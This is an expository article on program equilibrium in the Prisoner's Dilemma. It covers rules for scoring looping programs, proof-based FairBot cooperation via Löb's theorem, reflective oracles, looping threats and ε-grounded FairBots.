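| Player 1 loops | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

Looping is now the best reply to a program that always defects, because it earns 0 instead of −1. Two programs that always defect are therefore no longer an equilibrium. In a new equilibrium, one player loops and earns 0, while the other always defects and earns 2. The looping player would do worse by cooperating or defecting, and the defector already has the highest payoff in the game.

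The shift also limits how severely players can be punished. The minimax payoff of the shifted base game is −1, but a player can now always get 0 by looping, so no punishment can push anyone below 0. This rules out some agreements. In the original game, Player 2 could agree to always cooperate while Player 1 cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 3.5 to Player 1 and 1.5 to Player 2. After the shift, these become 1.5 and −0.5, and Player 2 would rather loop. Mutual cooperation is still possible because it gives each player 1. If we subtract 4 instead of 2, it gives each player −1, and both prefer to loop.

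The discount rewards delay when payoffs are negative, because multiplying −1 by a number between 0 and 1 brings it closer to zero. A player who expects mutual defection therefore gains by delaying it. After a trillion steps the loss is about 0.37, and it keeps shrinking as the program runs. Fortnow and Santhanam point out that negative payoffs would lead players to procrastinate. They consider only positive payoffs, partly for this reason and partly because it is hard to say what should happen if one player finishes and the other in effect never plays.

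Tewolde's result does not apply because it requires the shift to change the payoffs of all of a player's own options by the same amount. Subtracting 2 from the base game's payoffs lowers the payoff of a program that halts after t steps by 2δᵗ, which is almost 2 for a fast program and almost 0 for a very slow one. The payoff of a program that loops does not change.

An organiser could avoid negative payoffs by first adding a large constant to every payoff in the base game, but this also changes the players' incentives. In the original game, mutual cooperation is better than immediate mutual defection if the programs reach it in less than about 1.1 trillion steps. If we add 100 to every payoff, we compare 103 with 101, and the limit falls to about 20 billion steps. The discount also applies to the extra 100 points, so the same delay takes away far more points, while cooperation still gains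 only 2.

Making the payoff for looping very negative would not be enough either, because a player who faces a loss would still gain by delaying, as long as the program eventually halted. Subtracting a fixed amount for each step would avoid the problem, because any delay would lower the payoff, and the total deducted for running forever would exceed any possible gain. The model of Halpern and Pass allows such deductions. It also records a machine that never halts as outputting a special symbol, ω, and the game's designer can assign whatever payoff is appropriate to that symbol.

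## Counting a looping program as if it had defected or cooperated

The organiser can also treat a looping program as if it had chosen one of the ordinary actions. Oesterheld offers this rule as an alternative to allowing only programs that halt, and suggests defection as the default action. If a program uses random numbers, the rule adds its probability of looping to its probability of taking the default action. With defection as the default, a program that cooperates 60% of the time, defects 30% and loops 10% counts as defecting 40% of the time.

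If a looping program is assigned a default action, the base game's payoff table covers every case. Fortnow's rule instead gives a looping program a payoff of zero, so the players' incentives depend on how zero compares with the game's other payoffs. A default action avoids this dependence because adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs also adds it to the payoff for looping.

Threatening to loop is also no stronger than threatening to defect under either rule. If looping counts as defecting, a program that loops unless its opponent cooperates has the same effect as one that defects instead of looping, so a player can still get at least 1 against it by always defecting. If looping counts as cooperating, it doesn't punish an opponent who defects.

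### Two plain copiers under each default

Oesterheld does not apply the rule to plain copiers, so what follows is a calculation from the payoff table and not a published result.

Suppose looping counts as defecting. Two plain copiers both loop, so each player gets 1. If one player switches to a program that always cooperates, the other player's copier runs it and cooperates too, and both get 3. Two copiers are therefore not a program equilibrium.

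If looping counts as cooperating, two copiers get 3 each. To see whether a player can do better, suppose Player 2 switches to a program that defects with probability r and otherwise cooperates or loops:

1. Player 1's copier runs this program with fresh random numbers. The run returns "defect" with probability r, and the copier then defects.
2. Otherwise the run returns "cooperate" or never ends. The copier then cooperates or loops, and both count as cooperating.
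3. Player 2 therefore earns 1 point from defecting with probability r, and 3 points from the copier's cooperation with probability 1 − r. The total is r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r.

This is never more than 3, so neither player gains by switching, and two copiers are an equilibrium.

| | Looping counts as defecting | Looping counts as cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both players submit plain copiers | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
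| One switches to always cooperating | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| One switches to always defecting | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Are two copiers an equilibrium? | No | Yes |

Cooperation as the default has a cost, though, because it can make other simulating programs exploitable. Consider a more careful copier, which first checks whether its opponent would cooperate even with a defector:

```
run the opponent's program against one that always defects
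if it cooperates:
    defect
else:
    run the opponent's program against this program
    play whatever action comes out
```

No opponent that halts and doesn't use random numbers can get 4 from the careful copier. But suppose the opponent loops when it reads the program that always defects, and defects when it reads anything else. The careful copier then never gets past its first line. If looping counts as cooperating, the copier's owner gets 0 and the opponent gets 4. If looping counts as defecting, both get 1.

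### Why the organiser cannot apply the rule exactly

The organiser can easily see that two plain copiers loop, and so can score that game. But because of the halting problem, no method can tell for every program whether it will halt. The organiser can't record a defection just because a program is still running, since it may be about to cooperate.

The default also applies only to the programs that the players submit. If a program runs another program and that run loops, the first program keeps waiting and never receives a default action.

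The diagonal argument rules out adding an instruction that returns any program's action, including the default action assigned to programs that never halt. A program could use the instruction to look up its own action and do the opposite.

### Programs that carry their own default

A program can instead contain its own default, which it uses if it fails to learn what its opponent will do. The best-known example is the FairBot of Barasz and colleagues, which looks for a proof and doesn't run its opponent:

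```
if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with this program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. These axioms can describe programs because texts and computations can be encoded as numbers. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since there is a short proof that it does. If the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements, there is no proof that a program that always defects will cooperate, so FairBot defects against it. A looping opponent doesn't cooperate either, so FairBot defects against it too.

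For the same reason, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. If two FairBots cooperate with each other, they are therefore an equilibrium, because a player who switches programs can never get 4.

It isn't obvious that they cooperate, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. This looks like the copiers' regress, but a copier has to follow its opponent's run to the end, including any runs the opponent starts. A proof can establish what a program does without following its steps, and whether such a proof exists is a question about finite texts.

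Two such programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs do, and none at first gave the correct answer with a valid argument. Some expected each program to wait for the other until both gave up and defected. Others predicted cooperation for an invalid reason, such as that it would be better for both.

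### The argument from Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns statements of the form "if P has a proof, then P is true". If the axioms prove this for some statement P, they also prove P.

By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when they also prove P, even though people trust them to prove only true statements. For example, if they proved this implication for "1 = 2", they would also prove that 1 = 2.

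Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two FairBots whose source code may differ. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second FairBot's code shows that if A has a proof, B is true. The first one's code shows that if B has a proof, A is true. The axioms can prove both facts, because they follow directly from the code.
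2. If the combined statement "A and B" has a proof, then A has a proof and so does B.
3. Together, these steps prove that if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".
5. The proofs that the two programs are looking for therefore exist, and both programs cooperate.

The argument here relies mainly on Löb's theorem, whose proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself, much as a quine reproduces its own text. Let P stand for "A and B", and let S be equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P is true".

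1. Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is also a proof that S has a proof. Combining this with S gives a proof of P.
2. The axioms can carry out this reasoning themselves. They therefore prove that if S has a proof, P has one too.
3. The axioms also prove that if P has a proof, P is true. It follows that if S has a proof, P is true.
4. This last statement is equivalent to S, so the axioms have now proved S.
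5. Since S has a proof, step 3 gives P.

The argument doesn't work for mutual defection, although that outcome also seems consistent with the code of two FairBots. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, but it has no matching rule to defect if it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

### Reversing the default

Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. It is the reverse of FairBot, a version of which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). Two CUPODs with long enough searches defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems the more generous program. The Löb argument applies again, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

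The results are therefore the reverse of those for plain copiers. When the organiser's default is cooperation, two copiers cooperate, because they loop and the default applies. Two CUPODs also have cooperation as their default, but they defect because each finds a proof that the other defects.

Duclaux and colleagues settled what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left as an open problem. Their proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions when they play each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, its owner gets 4 and CUPOD's owner gets 0. The result, checked with the proof assistant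 Lean, holds for every proof-length limit that the two programs share.

### Making the proof search end

FairBot as written above is not an ordinary program, because no general procedure can tell whether a statement has a proof. A computer can check all possible proofs one by one and stop if it finds the right one, but if there is none, it will search forever and never reach the instruction to defect.

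Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by representing the players as formulas of arithmetic. A formula cooperates if it is true of the opponent and defects if it is false, so there is always an answer, even if nobody can compute it. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues give the programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement has a proof. When the programs' choices depend only on what can be proved about their opponents, a computer can often work out the result without searching for proofs, and LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that does this.

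Oesterheld's default rule would have the same effect. Suppose a program searches, with no time limit, for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and cooperates if it finds one. If there is no proof, the program loops. Counting the loop as defection turns the program into FairBot, while counting it as cooperation would make the program always cooperate.

Critch solves this by limiting the length of the proof. His FairBot checks every text of up to k characters and defects if none of them is a proof that the opponent cooperates. There are finitely many texts, and each takes finite time to check, so FairBot halts against every opponent, including one that loops. A plain copier also halts against FairBot, since it only has to wait for the search to end. If k is large enough, FairBot and the copier also cooperate, by the Löb argument.

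The limit has to be high enough for the proof to fit. Critch and colleagues give the example of CUPOD playing a program that always defects. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD can't find even the simple proof that its opponent defects, so it cooperates by default and its owner gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

Two FairBots need a proof of cooperation that is at most k characters long, so knowing that some proof exists isn't enough. Raising k doesn't obviously help, because it changes both programs and therefore the statement they need to prove. Critch solved this with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which can be simplified as follows. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the axioms prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k)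 is true. Then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold.

This is because one general proof covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular k takes only a few extra lines that mention that number, and doubling k adds just one binary digit to its length. So above some threshold, the proof for k fits within k characters.

The two programs need not be identical or have the same limit. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. The maximum proof length includes an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's program. Any two fair programs cooperate if this allowance grows fast enough and both limits are high enough, so differences in spacing or programming language no longer prevent cooperation.

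FairBot with a limit therefore passes both tests for a safe program, although it does not simulate. It halts against every opponent, and no opponent can exploit it as long as the axioms are sound. Its main drawback is the length of the search. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, and a useful proof would be much longer. Theorem provers search more selectively, but Duclaux and colleagues still consider the complete search impractical. They work out what their programs do by proving theorems about them.

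### When one program relies on another's default

A default inside a program can be hard for other programs to predict, because the program uses it only after a search has failed. To prove that the program will use its default, an opponent must prove that the search fails, and this proof may be longer than any the opponent can find.

Duclaux and colleagues show why with a program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it defects against a copy of itself. The program cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. The program therefore defects, but this can't be proved in k characters or fewer.

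PrudentBot, another program by Barasz and colleagues, faces this problem. It is the proof-based counterpart of the careful copier. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. It therefore gets 4 against a program that always cooperates, while FairBot gets only 3.

If the opponent is FairBot, the second proof has to show that FairBot finds no proof that the defector cooperates. Contradictory axioms would prove every statement, including that the defector cooperates, so PrudentBot would have to prove that the axioms are consistent. It cannot do this from those axioms alone. Barasz and colleagues let it use an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself.

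An extra axiom doesn't solve the problem when all searches have a length limit. In one example from Duclaux and colleagues, DUPOC plays a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CUPOD. The program finds no such proof against DUPOC, so it cooperates. DUPOC cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own limit, that the program will cooperate. Nobody knows whether it can, because the answer depends on an open question about how long proofs of consistency have to be. If DUPOC finds a proof, the players get 3 each; otherwise DUPOC's owner gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

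### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes programs that can predict each other by using an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about probabilities. A program can query the oracle about whether another program cooperates with a probability greater than p, for any fraction p. The other program can use the same oracle, even to query it about the first program.

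This seems to allow the contradiction described earlier, in which a program looks up its own action and does the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids it by sometimes answering at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more than 50% likely to cooperate, then defects if the answer is yes and cooperates if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. If it answers yes half the time, the program cooperates with probability exactly 50%, and in that case the oracle may give either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can satisfy these conditions for all programs at once.

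Their original definition covers only programs that almost surely halt. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extends it to programs that may loop. Suppose a program cooperates with probability 0.3, defects with probability 0.5 and loops with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes if p is below 0.3 and no if p is above 0.5. In between, it may give either answer or choose at random.

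*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) require the oracle to answer consistently in this middle range, as if the program cooperated with a single probability from 0.3 to 0.5. Oesterheld's default of defection corresponds to 0.3, and a default of cooperation to 0.5. The oracle can divide the probability of looping between the two actions, while a fixed default assigns all of it to one.

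Jessica Taylor used such an oracle in a program called NicerBot:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    ask the oracle how likely the opponent is to cooperate
    cooperate with that probability
```

NicerBot can find this probability by asking an oracle whether it is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. NicerBot never runs its opponent, so it doesn't get stuck where a simulation would loop. The ε-grounded FairBot has the same structure but runs its opponent instead.

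When two NicerBots meet, each defects only if it skips the first instruction and then copies a defection. If their probabilities of defecting are d₁ and d₂, this gives:

- d₁ = (1 − ε)d₂
- d₂ = (1 − ε)d₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives d₁ = (1 − ε)²d₁, so d₁ must be zero. Both programs therefore always cooperate, and each player gets 3. Against a program that always defects, NicerBot cooperates only with probability ε. If ε is 0.01, the defector gets 1.03 on average and NicerBot's owner gets 0.99.

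Without the first instruction, the equations require only that d₁ and d₂ be equal. The programs could then both cooperate, both defect or choose at random with any shared probability, depending on the oracle. No equivalent of the Löb argument selects cooperation, a loss that *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* notes when comparing oracles with proof-based programs.

Access to the oracle does not guarantee cooperation either. Fallenstein and colleagues also consider programs that use it to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, taking the other players' actions as given. They prove that such programs always play a Nash equilibrium of the base game, so they defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

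No computer program can act as a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that a program can approximate one. Their algorithm starts with tables of rounded answers to the first few questions. It runs the programs in those questions for a limited number of steps, discards any table that conflicts with the results, and extends the remaining tables to more questions. The answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, but there is no general way to tell how close they are at any given time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach for players who must learn both the game and one another's strategies.

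Even a perfect reflective oracle would not let the organiser enforce a fixed default for looping programs. The organiser could use the oracle's answers to assign an action to every program, but would still need to know which programs loop. Leike and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle does not solve the halting problem, because it can answer at random, which removes the information needed to do so.

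## Leaving non-halting pairs out of the comparison, and the looping threats this permits

Cooper and colleagues assign no payoffs to pairs of programs that fail to halt against each other, so they don't have to decide what a loop is worth. This is convenient for studying programs that do halt, but it also means that a player can remove an opponent's best reply from consideration by looping whenever the opponent uses it.

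### Payoffs only for programs that halt together

The definition has two parts:

- A set of programs has payoffs only if the programs almost surely halt against each other.
- A program is a best response if it earns at least as much as every alternative that almost surely halts together with the other players' programs.

A program equilibrium is then a set of programs that are all best responses to one another. Suppose Player 1 submits a plain copier in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 2's options look like this:

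| Player 2's program | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 |
| Always defects | 1 |
| Identity checker | 1 |
| Plain copier | Undefined |
| Cooperates 99% of the time, otherwise loops | Undefined |

Always cooperating is a best response, because no program with a defined payoff earns more than 3. Two plain copiers cannot be an equilibrium, since they have no payoffs to compare.

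The program in the last row would earn 2.98 if looping counted as defecting. This definition excludes it from the comparison because it has a 1% chance of looping, and would exclude it even if that chance were one in a billion.

### Excluding programs or excluding pairs

Tennenholtz's organiser decides before the game which program texts are valid, and any valid program can then play any other. Cooper and colleagues exclude only combinations of programs, so a player's options depend on what the other player submits, unlike in an ordinary game. For example, Player 2 can submit a plain copier if Player 1 always cooperates, but not if Player 1 also submits a plain copier.

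An organiser who wants to exclude some programs but still allow simulation has no obvious way to choose which ones to exclude. The organiser can let either player submit the plain copier, but not both, even though it seems harmless because it halts against every program that always halts.

Giving both players the same list doesn't determine which list to use either. Two versions of Fortnow's program with different spacing loop when they play each other, but each halts against its own copy and against the programs that always cooperate or always defect. The organiser could therefore add either version to a list of those last two programs, but not both. This gives two equally good lists that can't be combined, because the combined list would include a pair that loops.

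Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, found a similar problem for algorithms that try to play rationally against other algorithms. Rational play is possible on many different sets of games and opponents, but each set needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

The choice can also change the result of the game. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which Player 1 receives $3 and either keeps it or sends it to Player 2. Sending doubles the money to $6. Player 2 then either returns $4 (fair) or returns nothing (greedy).

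| | Player 2 is fair | Player 2 is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps the money | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 sends the money | 4, 2 | 0, 6 |

Suppose only Player 1 may submit a simulating program, while Player 2's programs must ignore their input. Player 1 can then submit a program that runs Player 2's program twice, with fresh random numbers each time, and sends the money only if both runs are fair. If Player 2 submits a program that is always fair, the players get 4 and 2, and neither gains by switching programs.

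Suppose only Player 2 may simulate. If Player 1 always sends the money, Player 2 gets 6 by being greedy and 2 by being fair, so simulating Player 1's program gives Player 2 no reason to be fair. Player 1 therefore keeps the money, and the players get 3 and 0 in every equilibrium.

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovarík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which only one player can simulate the other, and must give up some payoff to do so. They find that simulation can create equilibria that are better for both players, but in some games it leaves both worse off.

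Excluding non-halting pairs avoids the need to decide in advance who may simulate, and it keeps some useful combinations that a list of programs shared by both players would lose. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, states that two FairBots form a cooperative equilibrium as long as at least one has an ε above zero and neither has an ε above 2/3. The other can have an ε of exactly zero, which makes it a plain copier. A shared list could not include the plain copier, because it loops against itself.

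### A threat to loop

The trouble starts when a player makes a program loop on purpose. Cooper and colleagues mention programs that loop forever after finding that another player has chosen the wrong action. The example below is not in their paper, but it follows from their definition. Player 1 submits this program:

```
run the opponent's program with this program as its input
if it cooperates:
    defect
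else:
    loop forever
```

Player 2 submits the program that always cooperates. Player 1's program runs it, finds that it cooperates, and defects. Player 1 gets 4 and Player 2 gets 0.

Player 1 cannot do better, because 4 is the highest payoff in the game. Player 2 has three kinds of alternative:

1. A program that always cooperates with Player 1's program, perhaps after a more complicated calculation, also earns 0.
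2. A program that defects with some probability makes Player 1's program loop with the same probability. The two programs don't almost surely halt together, so the definition leaves this alternative out.
3. A program that sometimes loops is out for the same reason.

Every remaining alternative earns 0, so the pair counts as an equilibrium. But Player 2's minimax payoff is 1, which defecting would guarantee in the ordinary game. Oesterheld tells Filan that this outcome can't happen under the usual folk theorem, because the player who always cooperates "would always want to defect". Player 2 still prefers 1 to 0 here, but defecting no longer leads to any payoff.

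Looping threats do not require simulation. Suppose both players submit the following program, which knows which player submitted it, as Tennenholtz's programs do:

```
if the other program is identical to this program:
    play the action agreed for my player
else:
    loop forever
```

If either player switches to a different text, the other player's program loops. The definition therefore leaves out every alternative, and each program is a best response because there is nothing to compare it with. This is true whatever actions the players agree on, so all four outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma become equilibria. In other games, even an outcome that both players consider the worst possible would qualify. A folk theorem based on this definition alone would include every payoff that the players can produce.

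The threat also works however unlikely Player 1 is to catch a deviation. In the game with $3, Player 1's program had to run Player 2's program twice. With a single run, Player 2 could be greedy a quarter of the time. Player 1 would then send the money three quarters of the time, and Player 2 would average 3 when it was sent, or 2.25 overall, instead of 2. With two runs, the overall average falls to about 1.69. But if Player 1's program looped instead of keeping the money, one run would be enough. Even if Player 2 were greedy only once in a million games, the programs would no longer almost surely halt together, so the extra profit would not count under the definition.

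### The same threat under the other rules

Other non-halting rules give Player 2 a payoff for defecting against Player 1's program. The results below are calculations from the payoff table, not published findings, and they ignore Fortnow's tiny discount for running time. In each case, Player 2 gets 0 by cooperating.

| Rule | Player 2's payoff from always defecting | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|
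| Only programs that always halt may enter | The organiser rejects Player 1's program | No |
| The looping player gets 0 and the other gets the best payoff for their action (Fortnow) | 4 | No |
| Looping counts as defecting | 1 | No |
| Looping counts as cooperating | 4 | No |
| Both players get 0 if either program loops | 0 | Yes, if programs can't use random numbers |
| Non-halting pairs have no payoffs (Cooper and colleagues) | Undefined | Yes |

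Under Fortnow's rule, and under either default action, Player 2's payoff depends on what Player 2 does when Player 1's program loops. The threat fails because defecting earns Player 2 at least 1, as it would against any action in the base game. It would also fail under Fortnow's variant that gives the halting player the worst payoff for their action, since Player 2 would still get 1 for defecting.

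If both players get 0 whenever either program loops, Player 2 gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects and has no reason to switch. Player 1 would lose 4 points if Player 2 did switch, but the pair is still an equilibrium.

With random numbers, Player 2 can do better than always cooperating. Suppose Player 2's program defects with probability r and otherwise cooperates. Player 1's program simulates it with fresh random numbers, so the simulated run may cooperate when the real one defects. This happens with probability r(1 − r), and both players then defect and get 1. Player 2 gets 0 in all other cases, so its average payoff at r = 1/2 is 0.25.

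Player 1 can repair the threat by running Player 2's program more often and giving up a small part of the gain:

1. Player 1's program runs Player 2's program ten times and loops if any run defects. Otherwise, it cooperates with probability 1/30 and defects the rest of the time.
2. Player 2's program cooperates if Player 1 has submitted exactly this program, and defects otherwise.
3. Player 1 gets about 3.97 and Player 2 gets 0.1. If Player 1 switches to another program, Player 2 defects, and Player 1 gets at most 1.
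4. If Player 2 switches to a program that defects with probability r, it passes all ten runs with probability (1 − r)¹⁰. Player 2 then earns 0.1 + r on average, so the overall payoff is (1 − r)¹⁰(0.1 + r). This is highest when r is zero.

Neither player gains by switching, and Player 2 again gets far less than the minimax payoff. Giving both players 0 therefore doesn't prevent looping threats, even when programs can use random numbers.

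### Halting that doesn't depend on the opponent's action

Looping threats do not affect the equilibria that Cooper and colleagues construct, because their programs never make any. They become a problem when the authors want to prove that simulating programs cannot reach certain payoffs, since a looping threat might reach them after all. For that proof, they consider only programs that "halt output independently". Programs do so if they meet two conditions:

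1. They almost surely halt against each other.
2. This remains true if one player switches to any program that almost surely halts on every input on which the player's original program almost surely halts.

The looping threat meets the first condition but not the second. Player 2's original program always cooperates and halts on every input. The program that always defects also halts on every input, so it is a permitted replacement, but Player 1's program loops against it.

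The identical programs that loop against any other text fail the condition in the same way. Although its name refers only to outputs, the condition also excludes programs that loop in response to the opponent's text.

The second condition permits only replacements that halt wherever the original program did. If it required programs to halt against every possible replacement, almost any simulating program would fail, because a simulator loops if its opponent loops. A plain copier paired with the program that always cooperates meets the condition, because any permitted replacement for the cooperator halts on every input, so the copier's simulation of it also halts. Cooper and colleagues prove that their own ε-grounded programs, including those for several players, also halt output independently against each other. The result of a simulation affects only which action these programs output, since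 they halt whatever the result is.

### Why this restores the minimax payoff

The argument depends on the fact that a player can always replace a program with one that ignores its input:

1. Take any equilibrium whose programs halt output independently.
2. Let one player switch to a program that ignores the others and plays a fixed strategy. It halts on every input, so it is a permitted replacement, and all the programs still almost surely halt.
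3. This alternative therefore has a payoff, and the definition of a best response has to take it into account.
4. The player's payoff in the equilibrium must be at least what the fixed strategy earns.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting earns at least 1, so no such equilibrium can give a player less than 1. In matching pennies, the fixed strategy of tossing a coin inside the program guarantees the minimax payoff of 1 on average, even against an opponent that simulates the program. The same argument works in every two-player game, because a player who may randomize always has a fixed strategy that guarantees the minimax payoff.

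With three or more players, a fixed strategy may guarantee less than the minimax payoff. Suppose Player 1 hides in one of two rooms, and two seekers catch Player 1 only if both search that room. Player 1 gets 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise. If the seekers choose independently, their best strategy is for each to toss a coin. Both then search any given room a quarter of the time, so Player 1's minimax payoff is 3/4.

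But Player 1 can't guarantee 3/4 with a fixed strategy. If Player 1 tosses a coin and both seekers always search the left room, they catch Player 1 half the time. Any other fixed strategy favours one room, and does even worse if both seekers search that room. The argument above therefore establishes a floor of only 1/2, and a floor of 3/4 would need a further argument. In the general bound that Cooper and colleagues prove for simulating programs, the player likewise first chooses how to deviate, and the others then choose the punishment that hurts most.

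### Accidental loops and very slow programs

The second condition also excludes some programs not meant as threats. For example, two FairBots that search for proofs without a length limit halt and cooperate with each other, but if one player switches to a program that always defects, the other player's FairBot never stops searching. The pair therefore fails the condition, just as a deliberate looping threat does, while FairBots with a length limit pass it.

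A player can also get around the condition by replacing the endless loop with a very long one. Suppose Player 1's program defects at once if Player 2 cooperates, but otherwise counts to 10¹⁰⁰ and then defects. It halts against every program that halts, so it meets the condition when Player 2 always cooperates. In the model, Player 2 can switch to defecting and get 1, since payoffs don't depend on running time. In practice nobody could wait that long, so Player 2 would face almost the same threat as before. Fortnow's discount would penalise Player 1 for such a slow program, while Player 2, whose program finishes quickly, would lose almost nothing.

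An organiser couldn't use output-independent halting as an entry rule either. Checking it would mean deciding whether the programs halt, both as submitted and with infinitely many possible replacements, which the halting problem makes impossible in general. Cooper and colleagues use the condition only to limit which equilibria their negative result covers. Their basic definition is unchanged, so the looping threat, with its payoffs of 4 and 0, is still an equilibrium. The definition also still assigns no payoffs when two players each submit a plain copier without knowing the other's choice.

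## The ε-grounded FairBot in two-player games

Two plain copiers loop because neither ever stops simulating the other. Oesterheld fixed this in 2018 with a program that occasionally cooperates without looking at its opponent:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program with this program as its input
    play whatever action comes out
```

Whoever writes an ε-grounded FairBot chooses the number ε in advance, usually a small one such as 0.1 or 0.01. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the program as a few lines of Python, which draw a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperate if it is below ε. The program can also use coin tosses. For example, if it tosses three fair coins and cooperates at once when all three land heads, ε is 1/8.

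### What happens when two copies meet

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. A game might go as follows:

1. The game starts Player 1's program, which draws 0.62. This is above 0.1, so it runs Player 2's program.
2. That run of Player 2's program draws 0.35, so it runs Player 1's program.
3. The new run of Player 1's program draws 0.04. It cooperates at once and ends.
4. The run from step 2 receives "cooperate", plays it and ends. The run from step 1 then does the same, so Player 1 cooperates.

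The game also starts Player 2's program, with fresh random numbers. This chain of runs may differ in length from the first, but it ends the same way.

A chain can end only when one of its runs cooperates without simulating. Every earlier run then copies that action, so both players cooperate with probability 1. The random numbers affect only how long this takes.

The action the program takes with probability ε therefore decides the outcome between copies. If that action were defection, two copies would always defect. If it were cooperation for Player 1's program and defection for Player 2's, with ε = 0.1 for both, the outcome would depend on which program stopped simulating first. Player 1 would cooperate about 53% of the time and Player 2 about 47%.

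### Why the chain of simulations ends

Each run ends the chain with probability ε, whatever happened before it. A chain has more than k runs only if the first k all simulate, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.1, about 35% of chains have more than 10 runs, 0.5% have more than 50, and fewer than one in 30,000 have more than 100.

An endless chain would have more than k runs for every k, so its probability is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ for every k. This bound tends to zero as k grows, so the probability of an endless chain is zero. Two copies therefore almost surely halt against each other.

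To find the average length, add up the probabilities that the chain has a first run, a second run, a third run and so on:

1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε

The game starts the first run, so the average number of simulations is one less than the average number of runs, or (1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.1, a chain has ten runs on average, nine of which are simulations. The game runs two chains, one for each player's action, for an average of 20 runs in total.

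The two programs don't need the same ε. One can have ε = 0, which makes it a plain copier, as long as the other's ε is above zero. Only every second run can then end the chain. If the other program has ε = 0.1, the chain averages 19 runs when it begins with that program and 20 when it begins with the copier.

A small ε makes the program slow, and Filan objects that the programs go "back and forth" without producing any new information. Proving mutual cooperation takes the same effort whatever ε is. Oesterheld replies in the interview that a clever compiler, the software that translates a program for the computer, could shorten the computation. It could detect that both programs have this form, pick the length of the chain at random with the right probabilities, and work out the final action directly. For two ε-grounded FairBots, it could output cooperation without picking a length, because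 every possible chain ends in cooperation.

### When defecting does not pay

Suppose Player 1 submits an ε-grounded FairBot and Player 2 submits a program that halts against it and defects with probability r. Player 1's program runs Player 2's program on the same input that it receives in the actual game. The simulated run therefore also defects with probability r, although its random numbers are different. Player 2's payoff follows in three steps:

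1. Player 1's program defects only if it simulates and the simulation defects. This has probability (1 − ε)r.
2. Player 2 earns 1 point from defecting and 3 points whenever Player 1 cooperates. The average is r + 3(1 − (1 − ε)r), which equals 3 + r − 3(1 − ε)r.
3. Defecting with probability r therefore adds r and costs 3(1 − ε)r. It doesn't pay if 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, which means that ε is at most 2/3.

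Two ε-grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium if neither ε exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above zero. Each player's incentive to defect depends on the other player's ε, which is the probability that the other player's program cooperates without checking.

The choice of ε is a trade-off between speed and exposure to defectors:

| ε | Average runs per chain, against a copy | Payoff to an opponent who always defects | Payoff to the FairBot's owner against that opponent |
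|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
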